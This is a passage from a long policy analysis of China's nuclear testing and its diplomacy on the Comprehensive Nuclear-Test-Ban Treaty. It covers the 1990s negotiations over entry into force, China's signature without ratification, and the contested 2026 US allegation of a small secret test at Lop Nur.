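In 1999 a US House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of obtaining such knowledge by spying. According to Schneider, the committee said that China had stolen classified information on every warhead then deployed on American long-range missiles and might also have obtained computer codes for weapon design. The most serious charge concerned the W-88, the most advanced of these warheads. The Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999) describes the stolen W-88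 material as general but secret information about the warhead's weight, size, power and internal arrangement, taken from Los Alamos in the mid-1980s. American analysts believed that China had tested a warhead with similar characteristics in the mid-1990s.

China denied the theft, and Zhang largely rejects the idea that spying helped it much. He rates the 535 about 80 per cent as efficient as the W-88. Similarity between the two warheads doesn't by itself show whether spying helped. Medalia pointed out that technology leads every country's warheads to develop in much the same way, whatever its politics, so two laboratories trying to save weight may reach similar designs independently. Stolen information could have shortened the design work and let China achieve more with a few tests, but the designers could not have learned from it whether their own version would explode properly.

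### Bargaining over the calendar

China had decided to speed up its nuclear tests before it promised a treaty. A CIA article dated 19 February 1993, listed by Richelson, reported the planned increase and linked it to growing pressure for a ban in 1996. Beijing announced its target of "no later than 1996" almost eight months later. This order of events supports Lewis's inference that China made the promise to fit the test programme.

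China had more to lose than any other country from an early end to the talks. If Marín Bosch had secured a treaty by April 1995 and China had stopped testing then, it would have missed its last four tests. Johnson writes that the Chinese and French armed forces were pressing for the treaty to be concluded no earlier than September 1996, and that this pressure was behind both countries' opposition to the clean draft in 1994.

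China could keep its objections quiet because France was objecting so forcefully. Johnson calls this sort of tactic "slipstreaming", in which a delegation hides its own preference behind another's stand. About ten other delegations, including Algeria, Indonesia and Pakistan, also worried that a clean text would come too soon, so China was not solely to blame for the failure. After Marín Bosch gave up, the negotiators accepted a target of September 1996, the date that suited the Chinese programme.

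A Chinese Foreign Ministry official told reporters in October 1994 that the deadline was "an artificial date just to show there is political will". He said the biggest obstacle to a treaty was the American refusal to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China dropped its demand for this promise in June 1996.

It was also unclear which event would end the tests. The official said that China had taken a political decision not to test after *signing* the treaty. Seven months later, a few hours after the test of 15 May 1995, a ministry spokesperson said that China would continue testing until the treaty came about (Cheng 1995, *China continues bomb tests in Xinjiang*). If that meant entry into force, tests could continue for years after the signing, and longer still if entry into force required a demanding list of ratifications, as China wanted. Gill and Medeiros suggest that Chinese leaders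 may at first have expected to test during this interval.

China adjusted individual test dates to suit its diplomacy. Johnson reports that Chinese military planners, guided mainly by weather and other site conditions, had planned the May 1995 test for early in the month, during the NPT conference. Diplomats from the other nuclear powers claimed credit for persuading China to wait. The conference ended with a promise that the nuclear powers would show "utmost restraint" on testing, and China tested four days after adopting it. Iran's ambassador, Sirous Nasseri, remarked that the nuclear powers' wish to secure the NPT had done more to deter testing than their moratoria.

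### The statements of June and July 1996

On 8 June 1996 China carried out a nuclear test and issued the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996), which the Conference on Disarmament circulated as document CD/1404. The ministry removed the doubt about when China would stop testing by announcing that it would test once more before September, "to ensure the safety of its nuclear weapons", and would then observe a moratorium. It also said that China had carried out only the minimum number of tests it needed.

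China conducted its last test on 29 July 1996. In the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996), circulated as CD/1410, Beijing declared that it "will start a moratorium on nuclear testing effective from 30 July 1996". It also called on other states to give up nuclear deterrence, promise not to strike first, withdraw weapons based abroad, refrain from building missile defences that upset the strategic balance, and negotiate a complete ban on nuclear weapons.

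The moratorium was not conditional on any of these appeals being met. It also had no end date and did not depend on the treaty's entry into force, so it ended the fear that China would keep testing while it waited for ratifications.

Observers disagreed about why China had tested on the day negotiators returned to Geneva. Poole thought Beijing wanted to limit the anger by finishing before the talks resumed. A researcher at VERTIC, the London group that had identified the October 1993 test, told her that China was also using the test as leverage in the last stage of the talks. Johnson told her that China wanted to help conclude the treaty early and knew that testing would be very hard once the text was agreed. Poole's and Johnson's explanations are compatible, and both assume that China already expected a treaty that summer.

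The Chinese press now treats the moratorium as proof of the country's restraint. *Holding the line* (2026), a China Daily opinion article for the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary, claims that China has conducted the fewest tests of the five nuclear-weapon states. By the usual count, China and Britain have each conducted 45, and by Zhang's count, China has conducted one more than Britain. The United States also disputes that China has stopped testing.

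### What the protests cost China

Other governments tried to stop the tests before the series began. When President Clinton extended the American moratorium in July 1993, he warned that if another nation broke it, he would have new tests prepared and ask Congress to approve them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). In a speech at the UN that September, he called on China to abandon the test it was preparing. China conducted the test within weeks, but the United States never resumed testing.

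Reactions grew sharper in 1995. The UN Disarmament Commission responded to the May test with what Johnson calls ritual regrets, and only a few states and campaign groups condemned it as a breach of the promise made in New York. At the end of June, the non-aligned members of the Conference on Disarmament declared that "conducting or intending to conduct" further tests raised serious questions about the nuclear powers' intentions. The statement named no country, but China had just tested and France had just announced that it would, which made it an awkward rebuke for Beijing.

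Japan did the most to penalize China for the tests. In late May 1995 the CIA reported that Tokyo might cut its grant aid to China below the previous year's level, and that the public and the prime minister's coalition partners were pushing for this. China tested again on 17 August, less than two weeks after the fiftieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Bellamy (1995) reported in *Peking takes its last chance to push the button* that Japan led the outcry. Japan later suspended its grants.

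The Japan Times later listed the aid cut among the reasons commentators gave for China's decision to sign. It is a weak explanation for the decision to stop testing, because China carried out the August test after the threat and two more in 1996. The suspension was also only partial, so China kept receiving some Japanese aid throughout. At most, the freeze gave China another reason not to continue testing beyond 1996.

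### The French comparison

Like China, France wanted both more tests and a treaty it could accept. On 13 June 1995 President Chirac announced that France would conduct up to eight tests between September 1995 and May 1996. He promised that they would be the last and that France would sign the treaty in 1996 if the text was ready.

The public reaction to the French tests was much stronger than anything China faced. Shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine, someone set fire to a French mission in Australia, and the Australian government froze part of its defence cooperation with Paris. French commandos boarded a Greenpeace ship near the test site, and broadcasters showed the footage around the world. French farmers and wine producers complained on the radio about lost trade. China sold fewer goods that foreigners associated with it by name, and it tested on its own territory rather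 than on distant Pacific islands.

Even so, Chirac did not cancel the series. France carried out five tests in 1995 and one in January 1996, two fewer than the maximum he had announced. It then pledged to dismantle its test sites, a commitment China did not make in its 1996 statements.

France became easier to deal with in Geneva before this series of tests began, so finishing them was not the reason. It accepted zero yield on 10 August 1995, three weeks before the earliest date Chirac had set for the first explosion, and Johnson dates its more constructive attitude on verification and entry into force from the same month. By then France knew when its tests would end and what it would learn from them, so a strict treaty no longer threatened its programme. It also badly needed to show that the tests would not wreck the talks.

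### Did the programme or the pressure decide?

Like France, China made its largest concessions after it had a fixed date for the end of its tests but before it had carried out the last one. On 6 June 1996, Sha gave up the exemption for peaceful explosions and accepted a supporting role for other states' satellites and sensors. China still had two tests to carry out. It conducted the first on 8 June and announced the same day that it would conduct one more.

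Two other concessions are harder to link to the end of testing. In March 1996, more than two months before China announced that it would stop testing, Sha dropped the Chinese wording on the release of nuclear energy. This did not harm the weapon programme, because the other nuclear powers had already moved towards zero yield. On 1 August, three days after the last test, he lowered the number of votes he wanted required to approve an inspection from 34 to 30. The end of testing may have helped here, but the United States was also refusing to reopen the text, and he had only a few weeks left.

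Outside pressure had little effect on whether China went ahead with a given test. China tested after Clinton's appeal, after Japan's threat, and days after promising restraint. Pressure did influence when it tested, as in May 1995, and seems to have set the deadline for finishing. China's weapon designers had been preparing for a ban since 1986, and Beijing sped up its tests in 1993 because it expected one. Without the prospect of a treaty, China would have had no obvious reason to finish by the summer of 1996.

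It is less clear whether China stopped testing before its work was finished. Schneider, citing Zhang's book, reports that designers were also working on a more powerful warhead, based on the 5×5's new primary, that would have been lighter than the 535. According to Gill and Medeiros, the military had recommended further tests. Zhao argues that China's nuclear establishment has unusual influence because of its secrecy and the honour the state gives it. If so, overruling it did the leaders some political harm at home. However, the designers had achieved a good deal by then, and any weapons laboratory can identify further tests that would be useful.

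Cheng reported that China had scheduled five tests for 1995, but it is known to have carried out only two, or three if the September event was a nuclear explosion. Its leaders may have cut the programme because of the protests. But the CIA had been reporting delays in the programme since October 1994, before the worst of the outcry, and was asking whether the delays would make China less willing to join the treaty. This suggests that problems at the test site were a more likely cause than a decision in Beijing to hold back.

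## Entry into force and China's signature without ratification

China argued for a strict rule on entry into force. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, and China is one of the nine states whose missing ratifications block it. China's July 1996 moratorium on nuclear testing did not depend on the treaty entering into force.

### Numbers, lists and waivers

A government that signs a treaty declares that it intends to join, but it takes on the full obligations only after it has ratified the treaty, usually with its legislature's approval, and the treaty has entered into force. Negotiators have to decide how many ratifications entry into force should require, and from which states. If they require too few, some states may give up an option that their rivals keep, but if they require ratification by particular states, any one of those can delay the treaty for all the others.

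Earlier treaties had easier conditions for entry into force. The NPT needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states. It took effect in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature, without China and France, which did not join until 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed any 65 ratifications. Johnson argues that this rule helped President Clinton overcome opposition in the Senate in 1997, because his officials could warn that the convention would start without the United States and leave Americans out of important posts.

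Several delegations wanted the test ban, too, to enter into force after a fixed number of ratifications. Japan suggested 30, and Australia and Indonesia suggested 60. They expected international pressure to persuade the remaining states to join once the treaty was in force.

Britain, France, Russia and China wanted a list of named states instead. They wanted the treaty to take effect only if it bound India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed out of the NPT and were thought capable of testing. Britain first suggested listing every member of the Conference on Disarmament. Russia preferred a list based on the International Atomic Energy Agency's records of states with reactors or nuclear research programmes. China combined the two approaches, proposing that the treaty take effect one year after ratification by every Conference member and every state that the agency knew to have nuclear power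 stations or reactors.

China was chiefly concerned about India, a neighbour it had fought in 1962. According to Johnson, China wanted to be an equal among the five recognised nuclear powers and did not want India to gain the same status or become a serious nuclear competitor.

The United States insisted only on ratification by the five nuclear-weapon states. For any longer list, it proposed ways to loosen the requirement, such as accepting ratification by 95 per cent of the listed states or allowing a "waiver conference". Under the latter proposal, if all five nuclear powers had ratified but the treaty had not taken effect two years after it opened for signature, the states that had ratified could meet and waive the requirement for the others.

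China called this "a kind of political discrimination against the five nuclear weapon states". The description was accurate, since a conference could have excused India from ratifying but not China. Mexico objected to the same feature, arguing that it gave each of the five a veto, and called it "multi-hostage taking". China also had reason to object because a waiver would have let the treaty enter into force without India. Some negotiators suspected that China objected because it wanted to keep testing until the treaty took effect.

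Other governments looked for ways to prevent a single state from vetoing the treaty's entry into force. Australia suggested letting each state that ratified waive, for itself, the requirement that every listed state ratify, as the Treaty of Tlatelolco does in Latin America. Critics replied that a shared monitoring and inspection system could not start up one country at a time. Austria proposed allowing the states that had ratified to apply the treaty provisionally among themselves. The United States objected that a provisional treaty could not legally require a suspected violator to accept inspectors.

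In March 1996 the British delegation suggested a much shorter list, made up of the states with nuclear facilities that no treaty barred from making nuclear weapons. These were the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan. China joined India in calling the formula discriminatory, even though it would have made entry into force depend on India's ratification just as China's own proposal did. The most likely explanation is that a list of eight would have given India the same status as China, as a nuclear power, instead of grouping it with several dozen countries that had reactors.

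### From 37 states to 44

Ramaker's clean draft of 28 May 1996 used an entry-into-force rule that no delegation had formally proposed. The treaty would take effect once it had been ratified by the 37 states due to host a main seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory in the International Monitoring System. Accounts differ on whether Britain or Canada thought of the rule. The argument for it was that a state willing to host part of the verification system had already shown some commitment to the treaty.

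Senior Dutch officials told Johnson that pressure from China and Russia had strongly influenced Ramaker. Both had insisted they would not negotiate on any chair's text unless it required ratification by all eight states. Ramaker later said he had meant the list of 37 as a placeholder, to provoke delegations into finding something better. But Russia's ambassador, Grigori Berdennikov, said he was satisfied and treated the article as final, and China and Pakistan quickly endorsed it.

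Scientists who had spent two years designing the network were dismayed that a technical decision about where to put a sensor now determined which countries could block the treaty. Two more countries soon added stations, which showed how awkward it was to link the two.

India reacted most strongly. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on 20 June that India would accept no wording that affected its sovereign right to decide whether to join. Since January, India had called for the nuclear powers to commit to eliminating their weapons within ten years. Many delegates thought this condition was an excuse, since India's politicians were openly debating whether to build a nuclear arsenal. According to later reports, a government that held office for 12 days in May had authorised tests but fell before it could carry them out.

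On the day Ghose spoke, Ramaker offered a more flexible rule. If the 37 states had not all ratified within five years, any 75 ratifications would be enough, unless a state that had ratified asked for a conference. The conference could then bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds vote, and a state that disagreed could defer its membership until all 37 had joined.

This would have met the most obvious Chinese concern. China could have ratified but stayed outside the treaty until India joined. China nevertheless rejected the paper at once, as did Russia, Britain and Pakistan. The rejection suggests that China wanted more than protection for itself, namely a rule that put pressure on India, or at least one that did not let the treaty go ahead without India. But the paper was also complicated, kept the unpopular list of 37, and arrived eight days before Ramaker's deadline.

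On 26 June India withdrew its stations from the monitoring system, which took it off the list of states that had to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. Ramaker then needed a list that India could not leave, so his revised draft of 28 June named 44 states in an annex. They were the members taking part in the Conference on 18 June 1996 that also appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of states with research or power reactors. The wording excluded Iraq because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by threatening not to ratify.

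These 44 are the Annex 2 states. Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all of them have ratified it. If it is not in force three years after opening for signature, the states that have ratified may call a conference to discuss how to speed up ratification. Ramaker had to assure India that the conference could not impose sanctions. The conference also cannot waive the requirement that all 44 states ratify.

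China had asked that entry into force require ratification by every member of the Conference on Disarmament and every state with nuclear reactors. The treaty required ratification only by states in both groups. This shorter list still included India, Israel and Pakistan, so China got more of what it wanted on entry into force than on peaceful nuclear explosions or inspections.

### Who insisted on it

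The British argued most loudly for a strict entry-into-force rule. Their ambassador, Michael Weston, said it would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated. At a bad-tempered evening meeting on 26 June, he reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook". Ghose answered that India was no longer a colony. During the G7 summit in Lyon at the end of June, after Clinton had raised the matter with Prime Minister John Major, the British government telephoned Weston and told him to be more flexible, but it was too late. One European diplomat nicknamed Article XIV "Britain's Revenge", and some suspected that Britain was retaliating against the United States.

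Russia was just as firm in Geneva, but may have had more room to compromise. A former State Department official told Johnson about a memo from Moscow proposing that, if the Conference failed, the five nuclear powers conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. If the memo existed, Russia could have accepted a treaty without India. Pakistan put the British list of eight into the negotiating text and supported every strict version that followed. It then voted for the treaty but declined to sign until India did, which disproved Weston's theory.

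The United States did not push for a strict entry-into-force rule, but did little to stop one. Its delegation concentrated on inspections and at one point tried to use the issue of entry into force as a bargaining chip with China and Russia. In early July, Washington decided that reopening the treaty text was too risky.

Sources disagree about how much the demand mattered to China. According to CISAC's summary of Zou's report, China "adhered toughly" to it late in the talks. Johnson, who interviewed Sha, writes that Sha confirmed binding the three was a very important objective. But Sha never called it a "make or break" issue, a term he used for inspections and peaceful explosions.

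Both accounts can be true, because China could be firm without making threats. Britain and Russia were already publicly demanding the same thing, so Sha had no need to say what China would do if it lost. His wording is also a poor guide to how firm China was, since he gave up the exemption for peaceful explosions after describing it in the strongest terms. Zou had reason to stress the point, because her report appeared in December 1998, seven months after India's nuclear tests, when a Chinese officer would naturally want to show that China had tried to prevent them. The pressure on Ramaker and the rejection of his June compromise support Zou's account of how hard China pushed. Neither shows that China would have refused to sign over the issue, and China never had to make that choice.

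### India's refusal and the vote in New York

George Perkovich, an American specialist on India's nuclear politics, had warned delegations in early June that requiring India's ratification would be self-defeating if India was unlikely to sign. Ghose went further in July, saying that any country that insisted on naming India did not want the treaty to enter into force.

This suspicion is plausible in China's case, since by the end of June China knew that India meant to refuse the treaty and could expect credit for signing something that might never bind it. But China then negotiated hard for six weeks over the inspection vote, and it would have had less reason to risk a breakdown over four votes if it had expected the treaty never to take effect.

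India also resented the result of that negotiation. Ramaker reopened his text to give China the 30-vote rule, but he would not reopen it for India, which proposed on 8 August that the treaty enter into force after any 65 ratifications. Newspapers in Delhi concluded that China had got its way because it was a recognised nuclear power.

India then blocked the treaty in the Geneva committee and, with Iran's support, refused to let the Conference send even a procedural report to the UN General Assembly. During a speech of thanks at the closing session on 22 August, Belgium's ambassador asked for the treaty text to be issued as an official document, and the Conference's president recorded the decision before anyone objected. Hours later in New York, Australia asked the General Assembly to take up the text.

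Australia's resolution had 127 co-sponsors, more than two thirds of the UN's members, so India gave up its plan to propose amendments. On 10 September only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it. Ghose said that India would never sign "this unequal Treaty, not now, nor later", and that the treaty would never enter into force while it contained Article XIV.

### What the other rules would have done

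The ratifications of the past thirty years give a rough idea of how the rejected rules would have worked.

| Rule | Who proposed it | In force by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 65 ratifications by any states | Japan, Australia, Indonesia; later India | Yes |
| 37 named states, or 75 of any kind after five years | Ramaker, 20 June 1996 | Yes, if the states that had ratified wanted it |
| 40 ratifications, including the five nuclear powers | Sweden | No |
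| The five nuclear powers, with a waiver for others | United States | No |
| All Conference members and all states with reactors | China | No |
| 44 named states | Adopted | No |

The American waiver would not have brought the treaty into force, because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. India's objections were therefore only one obstacle. Any rule requiring all the nuclear powers to ratify would also have kept the treaty from entering into force.

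If the treaty had required a set number of ratifications from any states, instead of the stricter rule adopted, it would have been in force by September 2005 at the latest, when China's ambassador counted 125 ratifications (Zhang (2005), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Zhang Yishan, Head of the Chinese Delegation*). China would then have had to choose between joining and watching other states fill the Executive Council, although governments might have behaved differently under such a rule.

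### What China's signature obliges it to do

China signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, straight after the United States. The Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, called it "only a first step" towards nuclear disarmament. *The Return of Nuclear Testing* (Alam and Singh, 2026), a brief for an Indian air-power institute, lists the complaints Sha made once the text was settled. These complaints concerned first use, national intelligence and the inspection vote, but not entry into force.

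Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, even before the treaty takes effect. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Many governments regard this rule as customary law, which applies even to states outside the convention.

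A signatory of the test ban would almost certainly break Article 18 by setting off a nuclear explosion, but not by maintaining a test site, running computer simulations or carrying out experiments with no nuclear yield. A tiny explosion is a harder case. The treaty bans explosions of any size, but a lawyer could argue that a tiny one left the treaty's main purpose intact. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since 1996, but they have never signed the treaty, so they have no obligations to it under Article 18.

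Ratifying would change China's legal position very little for now. A state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force has much the same duty as a signatory, and takes on the full obligations only when the treaty takes effect. China's ratification alone would not bring the treaty into force, because eight other Annex 2 states must also ratify it.

### Why China has not ratified

China's government sent the treaty to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the body that approves treaties. In 2005 Zhang Yishan told a conference on entry into force that the work was under way "in a serious and orderly fashion". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised in *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010) to "continue to promote the ratification". In *Uphold International Consensus on Nuclear-Test-Ban, Safeguard International Peace and Security* (2017), it promised that the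 government would "do its utmost" to push ratification. None of the three statements explained why ratification was delayed.

In November 2025 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published an arms control white paper reaffirming China's support for early entry into force and the moratorium. Its paragraph on the treaty mentions preparations to implement it, but not China's ratification. This may be a sign of fading interest, though ratification is less relevant to a general policy paper than to a speech at a conference on entry into force.

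Official assurances are weak evidence of progress. Zhang Yishan also said in 2005 that work on China's 12 monitoring facilities was going smoothly, but the first was not certified until December 2016, and six had been certified by August 2025.

Sha has offered the clearest explanation of why China has not ratified the treaty. In his 2014 essay, which the European Leadership Network also published, he attributed the National People's Congress's hesitation to American behaviour. The Congress does not normally hold up a treaty that the Communist Party's leaders want, so the hesitation is probably the leaders' own.

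The United States has given China reason to wait. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed a two-thirds majority. Republican senators argued that the ban would hinder the modernisation of American weapons and that others could cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The second argument was awkward for the American negotiators, who had opposed China on inspections and intelligence partly to satisfy the Senate. President Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification "immediately and aggressively", but never brought the treaty to a vote. The first Trump administration declined to seek ratification.

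But Britain and France ratified the treaty without waiting for the United States, and Russia did so in 2000, the year after the US Senate rejected it. China could have followed them without accepting any limit that the United States had not, because the treaty cannot take effect without US ratification. So a wish to avoid being bound before the United States cannot explain China's delay. China may want to save ratification as a concession to offer Washington, or it may prefer to let Washington take the blame.

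A second explanation is that India's 1998 tests made China reluctant to ratify. The tests showed that India, the country China had most wanted the treaty to bind, was still free to build the arsenal China feared. The timing fits, but the three Chinese statements do not name India as an obstacle. Article XIV also protects China, since the treaty cannot bind it until India ratifies.

The last explanation is that China wants to keep the option of testing. Alam and Singh report that some Chinese analysts see a possible return to American testing as an opportunity. If the norm against testing weakened, China could fill gaps left by its short test programme with less political backlash. Alam and Singh think that much lighter or different warheads would probably need new tests. But their evidence for the Chinese view is mainly a 2020 commentary on Guancha, a Chinese news site, which does not show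 what the leadership thinks. Ratification would also not rule out testing permanently, because the treaty lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A resumption of American tests would be an obvious case.

All three explanations may contain some truth, but none of them requires a strong motive, because China loses so little by not ratifying. As a signatory, it already receives the network's data and takes part in the preparatory work. Ratifying would bring it some praise and put pressure on Washington, but would not bring the treaty into force. China is also not isolated in holding out while the United States has not ratified either. This fits the view that China moves when a refusal would leave it nearly alone, as it would have in September 1996. Sha's prediction that China would follow an American ratification remains untested.

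In November 2023, during the war in Ukraine, President Putin revoked Russia's ratification, citing the American failure to ratify. Russia remains a signatory. The revocation made China's position more comfortable, because China and the United States are no longer the only recognised nuclear powers without a ratification.

### The treaty in late 2026

By July 2026, according to the CTBTO (2026), 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it. Tonga was the most recent, as reported in The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The totals were the same on the thirtieth anniversary in September. UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, on the website of the UN's disarmament office, lists 35 of the 44 Annex 2 states as having ratified. The other nine are:

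- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States, which have signed but never ratified
- Russia, which has signed but revoked its ratification
- India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not signed

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that progress on these nine states had stopped. Sputnik's *俄外交部：因美國等一些國家立場，《全面禁止核試驗條約》生效前景不明* (2026) reported that the Russian foreign ministry, on the anniversary, blamed the deadlock mainly on the United States. The conferences under Article XIV can do little except appeal to the missing states. The declaration of the 2025 conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, welcomed outreach by a group of eminent persons and a youth group.

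More than 90 per cent of the monitoring system's 337 facilities are already running, although the treaty has not entered into force. Signatories receive the data whether or not they have ratified. The Vienna organisation is legally still a preparatory commission, but it has nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year.

The treaty bodies that could settle an accusation do not yet exist. There is no Executive Council to vote on inspection requests and no conference of members to suspend a violator's rights. A government accused of a secret test has no duty under the treaty to answer questions or admit inspectors. Kimball warned that without inspections, very small explosions at the old test sites might go undetected and one state could accuse another of cheating, as the United States has recently accused China.

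## Has China kept to the ban since 1996?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a Chinese nuclear explosion after 29 July 1996. But the United States has since 2019 suspected China of small secret tests, and in February 2026 it gave a date for one alleged test. China denies the charge, and the evidence the United States has published is not enough to prove or disprove it.

China could hardly have hidden a test as large as most of those it carried out in the 1990s. The International Monitoring System (IMS) detected all six North Korean tests, and it can reliably recognise an explosion equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT. By the CIA's estimates, five of China's last seven tests were equal to at least 20,000 tonnes.

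The dispute is about much smaller explosions. Negotiators understood the treaty to ban any "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction", as Rusten (2026) explains in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, a brief for the Deep Cuts Commission, a disarmament project. Laboratories may still blow up plutonium with chemical explosives, as long as the chain reaction dies out. Outsiders can't easily tell such a "subcritical" experiment from a tiny nuclear explosion. China, Russia and the United States still do weapons-related work at their old test sites.

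China could not easily defend a tiny nuclear explosion as compatible with its signature of the treaty. In September 2016 China and the other four nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that any nuclear test explosion would "defeat the object or purpose of the treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

### From concern to accusation

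The State Department wrote in its August 2019 yearly report on other countries' compliance with arms control commitments that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018" (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The department did not conclude that China had broken the treaty, and the words "or experiments" left open the possibility that everything China had done was legal.

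The April 2020 report listed four reasons for concern: China might be preparing to run its Lop Nur site all year round, it was using chambers built to contain explosions, it was digging extensively, and it disclosed little about any of this. All four would fit permitted experiments. *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, called the claim about China much more nuanced than the one about Russia, and The Hindu noted that the April report gave no evidence of a low-yield test. In 2021 the Biden administration repeated the concerns about year-round operation and secrecy but left out some of the earlier allegations.

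On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, went much further. He told the Conference on Disarmament that China "has conducted nuclear explosive tests" and had prepared for others "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons" (DiNanno, 2026, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He gave a date for only one test, 22 June 2020, and did not give its yield. He also said that the Chinese military had muffled its explosions to hide them from seismic stations because it knew they violated China's commitments.

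Many accounts conflate the June 2020 test with the larger ones that DiNanno said China was preparing. For example, Zhou (2026), in the China Daily report *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations*, writes that DiNanno claimed the 2020 test had a yield in the hundreds of tons.

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, provided the evidence later that month. He said an IMS station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur. He called it "a probable explosion based upon comparisons between historic explosions and earthquakes", according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He also said it looked like a single blast, whereas mines typically fire a series of charges. He declined to tell NPR whether the government had other intelligence, according to its *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret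 Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

Anonymous officials have since claimed more. According to a Washington Post report of 9 March, cited by the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, American intelligence agencies believe China has carried out a series of very small tests in recent years. The agencies may well have evidence they cannot release, but outsiders cannot check it. The Polish research institute PISM wrote in mid-February, in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation. In October, Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the allegation still lacked independent confirmation.

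### What the instruments recorded

On 6 February Robert Floyd, head of the treaty organisation in Vienna, said in a statement that the IMS had detected no event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" (Floyd 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). In a second statement, on 17 February, he said that the network had recorded two very small seismic events on 22 June, 12 seconds apart, at the time Yeaw had given (Floyd 2026).

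The two statements are compatible. In the first, Floyd was responding to reports of a test with a yield in the hundreds of tonnes, and the network had detected nothing of that apparent size. In the second, he said that both events were "far below" 500 tonnes and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from the network's data alone.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found the signal independently. An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction, so it produces mainly compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves. According to Liang, NORSAR found strong compressional waves, which suggests an explosion, but warned that a natural earthquake can look the same when most of the evidence comes from one good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

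The signal was also faint. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), an earthquake education group in California, gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the Lop Nur tests of 1990 to 1996. Each one-point increase in magnitude means ground motion ten times as large, so the 2020 event shook the ground about 1/140 as much as the weakest of those tests. The Kazakh station is more than 700 kilometres from the test site.

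*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach 2026), published by the German research institute SWP, makes the most detailed public case for the American view. Rombach reports that the State Department estimates the explosion's yield at 10 tonnes, based on the seismic signal. If an underground cavity had muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield would have been 200 to 400 tonnes, far more than a permitted experiment would normally release. Rombach also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing.

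This argument partly assumes its conclusion. The event was too powerful to be a permitted experiment only if someone muffled it in a cavity, and the main reason to think someone did is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without a cavity, the signal would match about 10 tonnes of ordinary explosive, or a small earthquake.

The published locations do not support the collapse theory either. Floyd's positions for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, but an explosion and the collapse of its cavity would happen in the same place. Rusten puts both events more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the test site, while Rombach puts the source beneath it. Locating such weak events is difficult, and NORSAR said it could not determine the position precisely, so the error may be large enough to explain the disagreement. If so, the location is weak evidence that the source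 was at the test site.

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite photographs of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. This is weak evidence against a test, because China could have used another part of the very large site, or a tunnel whose entrance looked the same afterwards.

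### How small an explosion can escape notice

Seismometers pick up constant background vibration from wind, traffic, waves and small earthquakes. As an explosion gets smaller, fewer stations can distinguish it from this noise, and analysts lose the details they need to tell a bomb from an earthquake. The 500-tonne figure is roughly the size at which the IMS can *identify* a possible nuclear test. It can often detect much smaller events, but not well enough for analysts to tell what they were.

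The limit is lower in places that seismologists know well. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who wrote that the IMS might detect a new explosion of a few tonnes by comparing it with recordings of earlier ones at the same test site. Such comparison helps less if a state digs a new tunnel in different rock.

A state can also muffle the explosion, which is called decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock, which carries much of the shock away as seismic waves. If the device instead hangs in a large cavity, the hot gas expands and loses pressure before it reaches the walls. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang summarises, gave the largest reduction in apparent yield on record as 70-fold, achieved in a salt dome. It estimated that the reduction in hard rock would be only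 20- to 40-fold.

| Real yield | Apparent yield in hard rock | Apparent yield in salt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 2.5–5 tonnes | 1.4 tonnes |
| 400 tonnes | 10–20 tonnes | 6 tonnes |
| 1,000 tonnes | 25–50 tonnes | 14 tonnes |

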